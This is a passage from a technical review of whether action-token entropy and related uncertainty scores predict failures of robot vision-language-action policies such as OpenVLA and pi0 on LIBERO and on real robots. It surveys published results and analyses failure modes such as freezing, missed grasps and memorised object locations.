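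Entropy isn't a reliable guide to precision either. *ESPADA* (2025) found that it can stay low during repetitive motions that need no fine control. In a conveyor belt task, it was high during a brief phase that needed care, so the robot treated the phase as casual and lowered its arm too early. In a real-robot test that ran precise segments at twice the speed and casual ones at four times the speed, the entropy-based method succeeded in one of 20 attempts, while a method that also used scene descriptions and the distance between gripper and object succeeded in 16.

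### Splitting the entropy with a second model

Training a second model on the same data is one way to distinguish ignorance from variety. Where demonstrations are plentiful, both models should learn the same probabilities, including the same 50/50 split at the bottle. Where there are none, nothing in the data forces them to agree. For $M$ models with token distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

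$$H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + \text{MI}$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. On the right, the average entropy of the individual models measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information (MI) measures epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models give the same distribution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split in 2018. In theory, the mutual information is how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the outcome (*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025). A few trained models only approximate this quantity.

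With two models and a choice between left and right, the numbers are as follows.

| Model 1 (left / right) | Model 2 (left / right) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so its entropy is always 0.693. In the top row, both models have learned that there are two routes. In the bottom row, each model is certain of a different route, so at least one of them has learned something the data did not determine.

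A single policy provides only $p_1$, and with one model the mutual information is zero by definition. In the bottom row, either model on its own would have a token entropy of 0. Researchers describe the entropy of a single policy in different ways. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, treat it as a simple estimate of total uncertainty that mixes the two parts. Keller and colleagues regard such scores as mainly aleatoric, and argue that one model can't capture the uncertainty about its own function. Either way, no rule for combining one policy's token entropies can separate the epistemic part without further assumptions. (Training several large models is expensive, so a later section looks at cheaper substitutes such as dropout and reworded instructions.)

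The comparison also has to use the models' distributions, not just the actions they sample. Two identical 50/50 models would choose opposite sides of the bottle half the time, which would look like disagreement. This may partly explain a result from Römer and colleagues' tests with SmolVLA, a small flow-matching model. The distance between two policies' sampled actions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with task failure, while a comparison of the functions that generate the actions had a correlation of 0.71.

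### When the uncertain step doesn't matter

Aleatoric uncertainty can be harmless, as at the bottle, or it can cause a failure, as with the button that needs two presses. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a two-step decision problem to show that even a perfect policy can have misleading probabilities:

1. At the start, the robot chooses between actions $a$ and $a'$. Action $a'$ earns a reward of 1 and $a$ earns nothing.
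2. Whatever it chose, the robot moves to a second state and faces the same two actions. Neither earns anything.
3. The rollout counts as a success if the total reward reaches a threshold of at most 1.

An optimal demonstrator always chooses $a'$ in the first step and, because the second step is irrelevant, picks between two actions with equal probability there. If the learned policy copies this behaviour exactly, every rollout succeeds, yet in the second step the chosen action has a probability of 0.5 and the policy's entropy is 0.693 nats.

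The 0.5 is a perfect forecast of the demonstrator's action but a poor forecast of success. Used as a success probability, it has a Brier score of 0.25 on every rollout, while a constant forecast of 1 would score 0 because every rollout succeeds. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the practical example of a robot moving with an empty gripper, when it makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a policy that imitates them can be highly uncertain about the gripper without any risk to the task.

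Expert labels of the right action at every step wouldn't help. In the second step, about half of the labels would be $a$ and half $a'$, so the 0.5 would count as correct. Only the outcomes of whole rollouts can show that the second step has no effect on success. This is why Francis-Meretzki and colleagues argue that calibration needs rollouts labelled as successes or failures. They use these rollouts to train a small predictor, which a later section describes.

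Outcome labels aren't enough if the correction uses only the probability. Suppose that when the gripper token has a probability of 0.5, the robot always succeeds in free air but succeeds only half the time at the moment of grasping. If the two situations are equally common, a correction that maps each probability to one success rate will assign 0.75 to both, which is wrong in each case. The correction also has to depend on which token is uncertain, or when.

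### Why variance can mislead

Unlike entropy, the standard deviation of the movement depends on how far apart the possible movements are, so it is large when the model is split between going far left and far right. If that split comes from ignorance, the standard deviation is a better warning than entropy. In the bottle example, both routes are good, so a large standard deviation would be a false alarm.

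Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue against variance as a failure signal in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, because a successful policy can produce very different actions for the same observation. A robot may pick up any of several objects first, or grasp one from the side or from above. They argue for checking instead whether each action clearly belongs to one of the valid options. Entropy is low when the sampled actions form a few tight groups, however far apart, and high when they are scattered.

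Their method, FIPER, applies this to diffusion and flow-matching policies. It samples a batch of action chunks, divides the predicted hand positions into bins, and adds up the entropy over the steps of the chunk. A second score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, added up over a short window, exceed thresholds set from successful rollouts. It requires both because diverse or clumsy demonstrations can raise the entropy temporarily, even in a successful rollout.

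Combining the entropy and unfamiliarity scores gave a balanced accuracy of 0.78 across five simulated and real tasks, compared with 0.74 for entropy alone and 0.67 for unfamiliarity alone. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds mainly reduced false alarms. With one type of threshold, this rule left 65% of successful rollouts unflagged, compared with 5% for a rule that raised an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold. The policies were trained on single tasks and weren't VLAs, so these numbers don't apply to OpenVLA, but the argument against variance does.

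Entropy only partly solves the problem of several good actions looking like uncertainty. Two equally likely, tight groups of actions have an entropy 0.693 nats higher than one such group, and six have an entropy 1.79 nats higher. A policy with many valid options will therefore look more uncertain than an equally competent policy with one.

### Can action uncertainty still track unfamiliar states?

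A policy's actions may still spread out when the situation is unfamiliar, even if entropy doesn't measure ignorance in theory. Keller and colleagues found some support for this. They trained SmolVLA on demonstrations that covered three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Its sampled actions spread more widely on the other seven, and the entropy of its action chunks ranked the tasks by number of demonstrations with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. After ten rounds of additional data, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, while the correlation for a measure of disagreement between two policies was still 0.82.

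So the entropy distinguished tasks with no data from tasks with data, but was a poor guide to how much data a task had. Within a task, its ranking of failures was around or below chance. The disagreement score did little better there, with an AUROC of 0.55, because outcomes from the same starting position varied a lot between attempts.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) provides stronger support. It tested pi0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves objects or changes their appearance or surroundings. The variance across five action chunks sampled from the same fixed model detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.814. Comparing five versions of the model with slightly altered weights, which is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, raised this to 0.866. The sampling method's AUROC ranged from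 0.484 to 0.948 across the 12 test suites. The absolute AUROCs may be inflated for both methods, because each rollout's score was its maximum over time and failed rollouts usually last longer.

Neither study measured the entropy of action tokens. Keller and colleagues' "VLM entropy" baseline had almost no relation to success, but it uses the model's language tokens, so it isn't evidence against action-token entropy.

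The reply holds only if the action distribution widens away from the training data and its ordinary spread is similar across the situations being compared. The loss doesn't ensure the first condition, because it only scores predictions on recorded situations. To see why the second matters, suppose entropy is usually 0.6 in free air and 0.05 at a grasp, and an unfamiliar cup raises the grasp entropy to 0.3. That is a sixfold increase, but a threshold above 0.6 would miss it. A raw entropy score therefore works best on tasks with one sensible route and steady demands on precision.

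An unfamiliar input predicts failure only if it also impairs the policy. When Keller and colleagues altered SmolVLA's inputs, mild image noise made the wrist camera's view measurably unfamiliar but did not observably reduce success, while blacking out that camera reduced success to zero. Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would therefore give a false alarm for the noise.

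## Testing whether raw token scores separate failures from successes

To test whether token scores can signal failure, researchers run a policy many times and check whether failed rollouts get higher scores than successful ones. *SAFE*, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested static scores, which apply a fixed rule such as a mean or a maximum without training on past outcomes. All three used LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, and for OpenVLA the scores did little better than guessing. Tang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result on the easier LIBERO-Spatial suite, where mean entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.845.

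### The rollout-length trap

On LIBERO, failures last much longer than successes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues counted 199,279 steps across 500 OpenVLA rollouts on LIBERO-10, 52% of which succeeded. The 240 failures took 520 steps each, or 124,800 in total, which leaves an average of about 286 steps per success.

The extra length favours failures even when a score doesn't grow with the number of steps. An alarm goes off when a score first crosses a threshold, so the natural summary of a rollout is its highest score. A longer rollout has more chances to produce a high value. Suppose the score is independent random noise, a failure lasts 500 steps and a success lasts 200. The highest of the 700 values is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it comes from the failure is

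$$\frac{500}{500 + 200} = 0.71$$

This is the AUROC, even though the score contains no information about the policy. With OpenVLA's rollout lengths on LIBERO-10, the same calculation gives 520 / (520 + 286) = 0.65. Real scores at neighbouring steps are correlated, so both rollouts have fewer independent values, but the ratio between them stays roughly the same.

Averaging over the rollout avoids this bias, but the average then includes the steps after a mistake, when a warning comes too late.

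*SAFE* cuts each LIBERO rollout to the length of the shortest rollout of the same task and scores it by its highest value up to that point. This makes the comparison fair across rollouts of different lengths, but the resulting AUROC measures early warning and misses failures that happen after the cut-off. If the fastest success takes 200 steps and failures run for 520, the cut-off discards the last 320 steps of every failure, so a mug dropped at step 300 can't affect the score.

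| Study | How it handles length |
|---|---|
| *SAFE* and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, on LIBERO | Highest score up to the length of the task's shortest rollout |
| The same two studies, on real robots | Highest score over the whole rollout, which has a fixed length for each task |
| *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* | An alarm at any step counts, so failures get more chances |
| Valle and colleagues, discussed below | Average over every step |

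### Results on LIBERO-10

*SAFE* trained its learned detectors on seven of the ten tasks and set aside the other three as unseen. It then measured AUROC on held-back rollouts from the seen tasks and on all 150 rollouts from the unseen ones, and repeated this three times with different tasks set aside. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues followed the same procedure with 21 random splits. A static score needs no training, so its seen and unseen columns differ only in the rollouts they cover.

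Each cell below gives the AUROC on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The last row is for a small recurrent network that *SAFE* trained on the policy's internal features, using rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

| Score | OpenVLA, *SAFE* | OpenVLA, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | pi0-FAST, *SAFE* | pi0-FAST, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest $-\ln p$ of any selected token | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
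| Mean $-\ln p$ | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.48 |
| Highest entropy | 0.53 / 0.53 | – | 0.47 / 0.63 | – |
| Mean entropy | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| Network trained on internal features | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

OpenVLA's static scores all have AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.56. With 150 rollouts, about half of them failures, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.05, so most of these results are indistinguishable from chance. A poor choice between the current score and its running sum doesn't explain them, because *SAFE* tried both for each rule and kept whichever did better on the seen tasks.

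For pi0-FAST, one rule did better than chance in both studies. Scoring by the least probable token, which has the highest $-\ln p$, reached 0.69 and 0.63 on unseen tasks. The first figure has a standard deviation of 0.14 across three splits, so the second is the safer estimate. The contrast with OpenVLA may arise because the two policies fail in different ways. According to *SAFE*, when pi0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its actions mostly become unstable and the arm moves out of the camera's view. In most of OpenVLA's failures, the robot freezes or shakes around one position. A policy with unstable actions is more likely to produce an improbable token than one that repeats the same command.

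The choice of tasks can also shift the AUROC in either direction. Suppose two tasks have equal numbers of rollouts, but one has a 90% success rate and the other 10%. Suppose also that the score is constant within each task and higher on the harder one, perhaps because that task involves looser movements. Pooling the rollouts gives an AUROC of 0.90, although the score is the same for failures and successes within each task. If the easier task has the higher score instead, the AUROC is 0.10. The same effect can occur with three unseen tasks, and it may be why the AUROC of the highest entropy for pi0-FAST had a standard deviation of 0.20 across *SAFE*'s splits. Averaging over 21 splits reduces the noise from this effect, but only computing the AUROC separately for each task removes it.

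Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also tested a model called UniVLA, which uses the FAST tokenizer and succeeded in 90.6% of its LIBERO-10 rollouts. It is a different model from Bu and colleagues' UniVLA, which has four learned codes. On unseen tasks, the tested model's mean $-\ln p$ had an AUROC of 0.40, so successes tended to get higher warning scores than failures. Reversing the sign would give 0.60, but we would need labelled rollouts to know that this model needs the reversal. The highest $-\ln p$ had an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.90. Forecasting certain failure for every rollout would give almost the same values, so the highest $-\ln p$ had probably saturated.

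The Brier scores for the other models are also poor. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, OpenVLA's static scores had Brier scores between 0.27 and 0.39, while a constant forecast equal to the 52% success rate would get 0.25. Two of pi0-FAST's scores had Brier scores of about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.24 for its constant forecast. These results treat each raw score as a probability of failure. A negative log-probability can exceed 1, so a poor Brier score here is weak evidence of how well the same score could predict failure after rescaling.

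*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* provides a third test on OpenVLA, with a success rate of 51.0% and three random seeds. It reports balanced accuracy instead of AUROC, using a threshold that varies over time. It sets the threshold from successful rollouts on the seen tasks, so that a chosen share of successes (15%, 20% or 25%) should cause a false alarm, and averages the results over the three settings.

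| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| Mean entropy | 0.513 | 0.491 |
| Highest $-\ln p$ | 0.494 | 0.525 |
| Mean $-\ln p$ | 0.506 | 0.495 |
| The study's own trained detector | 0.852 | 0.834 |

These results look even weaker once we account for episode length. An alarm at any step counts, so failures, which have more steps, have more chances to trigger one. Suppose the score is independent noise at each step, the threshold is constant, and 20% of successes cause a false alarm. A failure 1.8 times as long as a success would stay below the threshold with probability $0.8^{1.8} = 0.67$, so the detector would flag 33% of failures. Its balanced accuracy would be (0.33 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.57. The token scores did worse than this, although the assumption of independent noise is crude, especially for a robot that freezes.

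These scores seem to be weak because a fixed rule reduces the token probabilities to one number, not because the probabilities are uninformative. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small network on OpenVLA's probabilities over time, it reached an AUROC of 0.73 on unseen tasks, about as good as the detectors that use internal features. In *SAFE*, a method that compares ten sampled actions reached 0.65. Other sections explain both methods.

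### Results on real robots

The two AUROC studies share two sets of real-robot data. In the first set, OpenVLA controlled a WidowX arm for 532 rollouts across eight lifting and pick-and-place tasks and succeeded in 244. In the second set, a version of pi0-FAST trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, controlled a Franka arm in 13 tasks such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and placing a marker in a cup. The second set contains 30 successes and 30 failures for each task.

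The five static scores that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.53 on unseen tasks with the WidowX arm, and between 0.47 and 0.50 with the Franka arm. *SAFE* reports a similar range for the Franka arm over five splits, from 0.46 for mean entropy to 0.54 for the highest entropy. The score based on the least probable token was pi0-FAST's best in the LIBERO simulation, but it did no better than chance on the real robot, with AUROCs of 0.49 in one study and 0.47 in the other.

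Every rollout of a given task ran for the same number of steps here, whether or not it succeeded, so failures don't get higher maximum scores just by lasting longer. The fixed length may instead inflate the scores of successes. The robot keeps moving after it completes the task, but demonstrations usually end at that point, so the policy's entropy may rise and give the success a high maximum score for a harmless reason. Stopping the score at the moment of success would again give failures more steps in which to reach a high score, so comparing rollouts over the same early window would be a cleaner check.

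The trained detectors also struggled on the Franka arm, where the better of *SAFE*'s two had an AUROC of 0.87 on seen tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones. *SAFE* suggests that the tasks were too diverse for their failures to have much in common. Some failures may be inherently hard to predict. When a person marked when each failed rollout first needed intervention, some on the harder benchmarks looked fine until the time limit, so the robot was probably just too slow.

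Francis-Meretzki and colleagues report 25 AUROCs for static scores on unseen tasks, across all five combinations of model and robot or simulator. The AUROCs average 0.49. Six are above 0.50, and only one, for pi0-FAST's least probable token on LIBERO, is above 0.60.

### Why LIBERO-Spatial might give better results

Tang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.845 for mean entropy on LIBERO-Spatial, far above the 0.46 to 0.59 it gets on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. In Zollo and Zemel's tests, OpenVLA failed 86 of 500 rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial. With that many failures, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.845 would be about 0.03. Even with only 14 failures, as with Bu and colleagues' UniVLA, it would be about 0.07.

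Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. The LIBERO-Spatial tasks share the same objects, so the movements are similar across tasks. A normal level of entropy in one task should therefore be roughly normal in another, so pooling the tasks does less harm. LIBERO-10 mixes tasks as different as turning on a stove and packing objects into a basket.

How well token entropy separates failures from successes may also depend on the kind of failure. Entropy can detect when a policy splits its probability between moving toward one bowl and moving toward another, but it need not rise when a policy gets stuck halfway through a long task. LIBERO-Spatial probably has more failures of the first kind, although nobody appears to have counted them.

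Averaging also dilutes a brief rise in entropy less on shorter tasks. If entropy rises by 1 nat for ten steps while the robot fumbles a grasp, the average increases by 0.045 nats over a 220-step rollout but only 0.019 nats over a 520-step one, where the increase is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Finally, the result depends on how much of the rollout the score covers. An average over the whole rollout includes the steps after a mistake, while *SAFE*'s cut-off removes many of them, so part of the gap could come from detecting failures after they happen rather than predicting them. Separating these explanations would require testing the same policy, score and cut-off on both suites. Until then, the 0.845 result supports testing entropy on short, uniform tasks but is weak evidence that it would work on long, varied ones.

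### Do token scores track how well a robot does the task?

Valle and colleagues tested whether token scores reflect the quality of successful rollouts, which can be clumsy, and then whether the scores separate successes from failures. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real-robot test scenes, they ran pi0 and two autoregressive VLAs, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. Each model attempted 500 scenes for each of four tasks: picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one inside another and stacking one on another.

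Together, the models produced 908 successes. Two engineers watched videos of these rollouts and graded the quality of each as high, medium or low. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.85), and a third engineer settled the disagreements. In a high-quality pick-up, the robot goes straight to the object and lifts it without hesitation, whereas a low-quality one involves long delays, several drops or repeated failed attempts.

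For each rollout, Valle and colleagues averaged four token scores over all the steps: the top probability, the top-two margin, DeepGini and entropy. They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the grades, where a positive value means that less uncertain rollouts got better grades. They compared successes with failures using the effect size $\hat{A}_{12}$, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Subtracting it from 1 gives the AUROC. They report $\hat{A}_{12}$ separately for each grade, so the AUROCs in the table below are averages over the grades, weighted by the number of rollouts in each.

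| Task | Model | Successes | Correlation of entropy with quality | AUROC of entropy against failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | OpenVLA | 32 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Pick up | SpatialVLA | 191 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Move near | OpenVLA | 69 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Move near | SpatialVLA | 104 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Put in | SpatialVLA | 42 | 0.55 | 0.57 (without two low-quality successes) |
| Put on | SpatialVLA | 69 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

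OpenVLA succeeded only nine times at putting one object inside another and six times at stacking, too few to analyse.

For SpatialVLA, entropy tracked quality on all four tasks. On the pick-up task, it also separated high-quality successes from failures well (AUROC 0.90), but it could not distinguish low-quality successes from failures (AUROC 0.48). The high-quality pick-up result is the best for a static token score in these four studies, and it comes from a short task with one object to grasp.

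Among OpenVLA's successful pick-ups, lower entropy went with better quality. But failed rollouts were usually less uncertain than low-quality successes. The AUROC against failures was 0.48 for high-quality successes and 0.29 for low-quality ones. Valle and colleagues observed that OpenVLA often failed without moving at all, and that in many failed rollouts the robot got stuck early. An average over the whole rollout then consists mostly of steps in which nothing changes. A robot that drops a can and tries again produces more uncertain tokens, but sometimes succeeds. A score's good correlation with quality among successes is therefore not evidence that it can warn of failure.

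Token scores weren't clearly the best guide to quality either. Command instability, measured by how abruptly commands change from one step to the next, had a moderate to strong correlation with quality in eight of the 12 combinations of model and task, and Valle and colleagues recommend it over the token scores. Like the token scores, it fails to flag a motionless robot, which looks perfectly smooth, so they suggest also checking that the robot is moving.

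They also found that reading off the token probabilities added 13 milliseconds to OpenVLA's 363 milliseconds per prediction, and 153 milliseconds to SpatialVLA's 751. Computing a token score takes much less time than running a model several times, but in this implementation the added time was not always negligible.

The table leaves out pi0 because it is a flow-matching policy and has no action-token probabilities. Valle and colleagues instead scored it with probabilities over discrete tokens, taken from the part of the model that runs before the diffusion process, and argue that this makes all three models comparable. But pi0's training loss compares continuous movements, so it doesn't train these probabilities to match what a demonstrator would do next. The robot's action also depends on the later refinement steps, which the probabilities don't cover.

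The results give further reason for doubt. The correlation between pi0's top-probability score and quality was 0.60 for picking up and −0.66 for stacking. Its entropy correlated positively with quality on both tasks. The two tasks use different robots and separately trained versions of pi0, so the sign of the top-probability correlation may depend on the version. DeepGini didn't separate any group of successes from the failures, with an $\hat{A}_{12}$ of exactly 0.50 in every comparison. This would happen if the model spread its probability so thinly over a large vocabulary that DeepGini was always almost 1. A trained policy's distribution over actions would normally be much more concentrated.

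Probabilities from the language part of pi0 may still carry information about the input, such as whether the scene looks familiar. They would then measure the model's internal state, which is closer to the features that *SAFE*'s detectors use than to the action-token probabilities of OpenVLA or SpatialVLA. The pi0 results are therefore not evidence for or against token entropy as a warning of failure in autoregressive policies.

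## Why a policy can fail while its tokens look certain

Static token scores barely detect OpenVLA's failures on long tasks, so many of those failures probably happen while the model gives its tokens ordinary or high probabilities. This can happen in several ways, and each calls for a different check.

### A missed grasp, step by step

*SAFE* includes a simulated rollout in which OpenVLA misses the object but still goes through the motion of placing it. A version of pi0 made the same mistake. If the task were to put a bowl on a plate, a policy making this mistake would miss the bowl and then move to the plate as if it were holding the bowl.

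| Stage | What the robot does | What the demonstrations contain | Expected token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | The hand moves above the bowl | The same movement | Moderate, because routes and speeds vary |
| Close | The gripper closes 2 cm to one side of the bowl | Closing at nearly the same place | Perhaps a brief rise |
| Lift | The empty gripper rises | Lifting after closing | Low |
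| Carry | The hand moves to the plate | Carrying after lifting | Low to moderate |
| Release | The gripper opens above the plate | Opening above the plate | Low |
| Wait | The hand hovers until the step limit | Nothing, because the demonstrations have ended | Hard to predict |

The last column is a prediction. *SAFE* plots the score of its trained detector for these rollouts, not the token probabilities.

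OpenVLA's LIBERO demonstrations include no failures, so a closed gripper rising from the table almost always held something. A network that moves to the plate because the gripper has closed therefore gets nearly the same training loss as one that moves because it sees the bowl in the gripper. The two behave differently only after a missed grasp, which the data hardly cover.

Token probability measures how likely the policy is to choose an action, not whether the task will succeed. If the policy assigns "move toward the plate" a probability of 0.95 whether or not the bowl is in the gripper, no threshold can separate the two cases. *ActionGround* (2026) makes the related point that VLAs have no built-in representation of the phase a task has reached. In its experiments, policies moved sideways at the moment of contact, which led to the gripper closing too early and grasping nothing.

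You can check for this by watching videos of about 20 failed rollouts, marking the step where each went wrong, and comparing the token score there with the score at the same stage of successful rollouts. If the scores are similar, the problem is the score itself, and a better threshold won't fix it.

### The mistake is already over

Some errors can't be undone. If a bottle rolls off the table at step 150 of a 520-step rollout, the policy can't recover in the remaining 370 steps. But OpenVLA's only visual input is the current image, so its token probabilities can return to normal as soon as the arm resumes a familiar movement.

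Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, describe this pattern in OpenVLA on LIBERO: many failures have low entropy at most steps and only brief spikes near the start of the failure. Their main evidence is indirect. On LIBERO-10, the mean entropies of failed and successful rollouts overlap almost completely, and a score that looks for short periods of high entropy does better. (A later section examines that score.)

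The pattern is easy to check in a simulator, which records where every object is. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) log a drop when a held object falls by more than 0.06 simulator units and ends up more than 0.12 from the hand. One can then compare the token score just before and after each drop and measure how long any spike lasts.

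### The robot freezes or repeats itself

OpenVLA picks the most probable token every time, so the same image always produces the same action. If that action barely moves the arm, the next image is almost identical and the robot can stay stuck. This may be why the robot freezes in so many of OpenVLA's failed LIBERO rollouts.

*VREgo* (2026) traced how a robot got stuck in this way, using a policy trained on demonstrations that people recorded with headsets. After setting an object down, the people kept their hands still for a median of 28 frames, about a second, before letting go. The policy predicted eight steps at a time. When the robot's hand stayed still for all eight, the next image was the same, so the next prediction was too, and the gripper never opened. The policy opened the gripper itself in only 9 of the 67 episodes in which it set the cube down when trained on data from one device,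 and in 24 of 73 when trained on data from another.

The same pauses would be a problem for a policy that outputs tokens, which this one doesn't. Suppose the 28 frames look identical, and the demonstrator keeps the gripper closed in 27 of them and opens it in one. A policy that matches the demonstrations exactly gives "closed" a probability of 27/28, or 0.96, and its token entropy is 0.15 nats. If it always picks the most probable token, it will keep the gripper closed forever, and its entropy will stay low the whole time. Sampling from the same probabilities would open the gripper after 28 frames on average.

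Low entropy can therefore be a sign of failure. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied a robot's recent actions were, using the policy's internal representation of each action over a sliding window. This measure is not token entropy, but it shows how different failures can push a score in opposite directions. In pi0's LIBERO rollouts, it fell sharply when the robot froze and rose sharply when the robot drifted erratically. In a "phantom grasp", where the robot acts as if it holds an object it never picked up, the main change was that the actions became less closely related to changes in the robot's observations.

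A simple classifier using only action variety reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 for pi0 and 0.88 for pi0.5 on LIBERO-10. The signal associated with phantom grasps reached 0.84 for pi0.5 but only 0.55 for pi0, so a missed grasp may be harder to detect than a freeze.

Freezing is also the easiest of these problems to detect without token probabilities. A monitor can count how many steps in a row the policy outputs the same seven tokens, or time how long the hand stays within a few millimetres of one position. The limit for flagging a freeze should be longer than the longest pause in successful rollouts, because some pauses are part of the task.

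### The object is missing and the policy carries on

*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false completion when a policy acts as though it has finished although the goal is visibly unmet. The paper argues that policies rely too much on proprioception, the robot's own readings of its joints and gripper, and too little on the cameras.

In a test on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup, the experimenters closed the gripper early, near the cup, so that the proprioceptive readings looked like a successful grasp while the camera showed an empty gripper. pi0 went on to the goal in 46 of 50 trials and returned to the cup in four. When they replaced the proprioceptive readings with zeros, it went on in only 17 trials and returned in 33. But its success rate on the normal task fell from 70% to 40%, so the policy also needs information from those readings.

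This explains pi0's behaviour better than OpenVLA's. OpenVLA receives no proprioceptive readings, so its missed grasps must have another cause, such as the link between a closed gripper and a held object in the training data. Even without these readings, pi0 continued the task empty-handed in a third of the trials.

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark on LIBERO that includes five tasks in which the robot drops the object partway through. Average success was 13% for OpenVLA, 18% for UniVLA and 37% for pi0-FAST. These rates don't show how often the policies ignored the drop, because a policy can go back for the object and still fail to pick it up. They also don't show whether the token probabilities changed.

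Repeating the early-closing test on an autoregressive policy and recording its token entropies could answer both questions. If the entropies are the same with and without the cup, the score can't detect an empty gripper. A direct sensor check would be more reliable, because fingers that close all the way are probably not holding a cup.

### The policy has memorised where things were

LIBERO's test scenes look much like its training scenes, so a policy can do well by learning where to move in a familiar scene without locating the object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that reported success rates above 90% largely reflect this kind of memorisation.

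*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested five VLAs by swapping the requested object with another object and leaving the instruction unchanged. The models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the place where the requested object had been during training, which now held the other object.

In that test, the policies could have taken the location from either the scene or the instruction, since both pointed to the same place. A second test kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. Three models went to the location from the scene's original task. The pi family went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so it had linked the location to the words rather than the picture.

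These tests measure where the gripper closes but don't measure the policy's confidence. If a policy ignores an object's position, though, moving the object should barely change the policy's token probabilities, so it would reach for the wrong place with its usual confidence. This could partly explain why, in Lee and Har's tests of pi0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, the spread of sampled actions predicted failure no better than chance on some suites.

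Moving the target object by 10 cm and rerunning the policy from the same starting position can expose a failure that token scores will not catch. The policy has failed in this way if the hand still goes to the object's old location and the token entropies match those of the original run.

### The camera view changes

Suppose someone knocks the camera so that everything in the image appears 3 cm further left. A policy that steers by the distance between the hand and the bowl may be unaffected, because both have shifted, but one that links image positions to arm movements will reach 3 cm to one side. The image still looks like an ordinary scene, so the token probabilities may not change much.

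Visual changes reduce success. LIBERO-Plus varies the camera, robot, lighting, background, noise, layout and wording. OpenVLA-OFT, the revised OpenVLA recipe, exceeded 97% success on standard LIBERO. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports that it averaged about 68% on LIBERO-Plus, and about 80% after training that included such variations.

In Mahato and Ren's test, a black rectangle over part of the image cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They also measured action disagreement, which is how much the predicted action varies under small random image shifts. Within failed rollouts, it separated steps close to failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.496, about chance, so the policy's actions became no less stable as failure approached. This is the closest published evidence that OpenVLA stays confident under a visual shift, although the study didn't measure token entropy.

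Anyone with recorded rollouts can make that missing measurement by shifting or covering part of the images, recomputing the token entropies, and checking whether they rise under the same changes that reduce success in simulation. If they don't, comparing the current view with a reference photograph of the workspace is a better safeguard against a moved camera.

### Do internal activations carry more than the probabilities?

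A VLA computes its token probabilities from the features in its last layer, so those features contain at least as much information as the probabilities. The practical question is whether any extra information helps to predict failure.

*SAFE* plotted last-layer features from many rollouts in two dimensions, with similar features close together. For pi0-FAST on LIBERO-10, features from failing rollouts gathered in one region regardless of the task. In one example, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it. OpenVLA's failures instead formed many small clusters, which is consistent with the robot freezing in different positions. On the real Franka arm, successes and failures weren't easy to separate.

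Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 rollouts per condition, and recorded the activations of one layer at each step. They fitted a logistic regression probe on the covered images to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, then applied it without changes to images shifted sideways or vertically (camera jitter). The table gives the probe's AUROC for ranking steps within failed rollouts.

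| Score | Covered images | Camera jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 8 | 0.952 | – |
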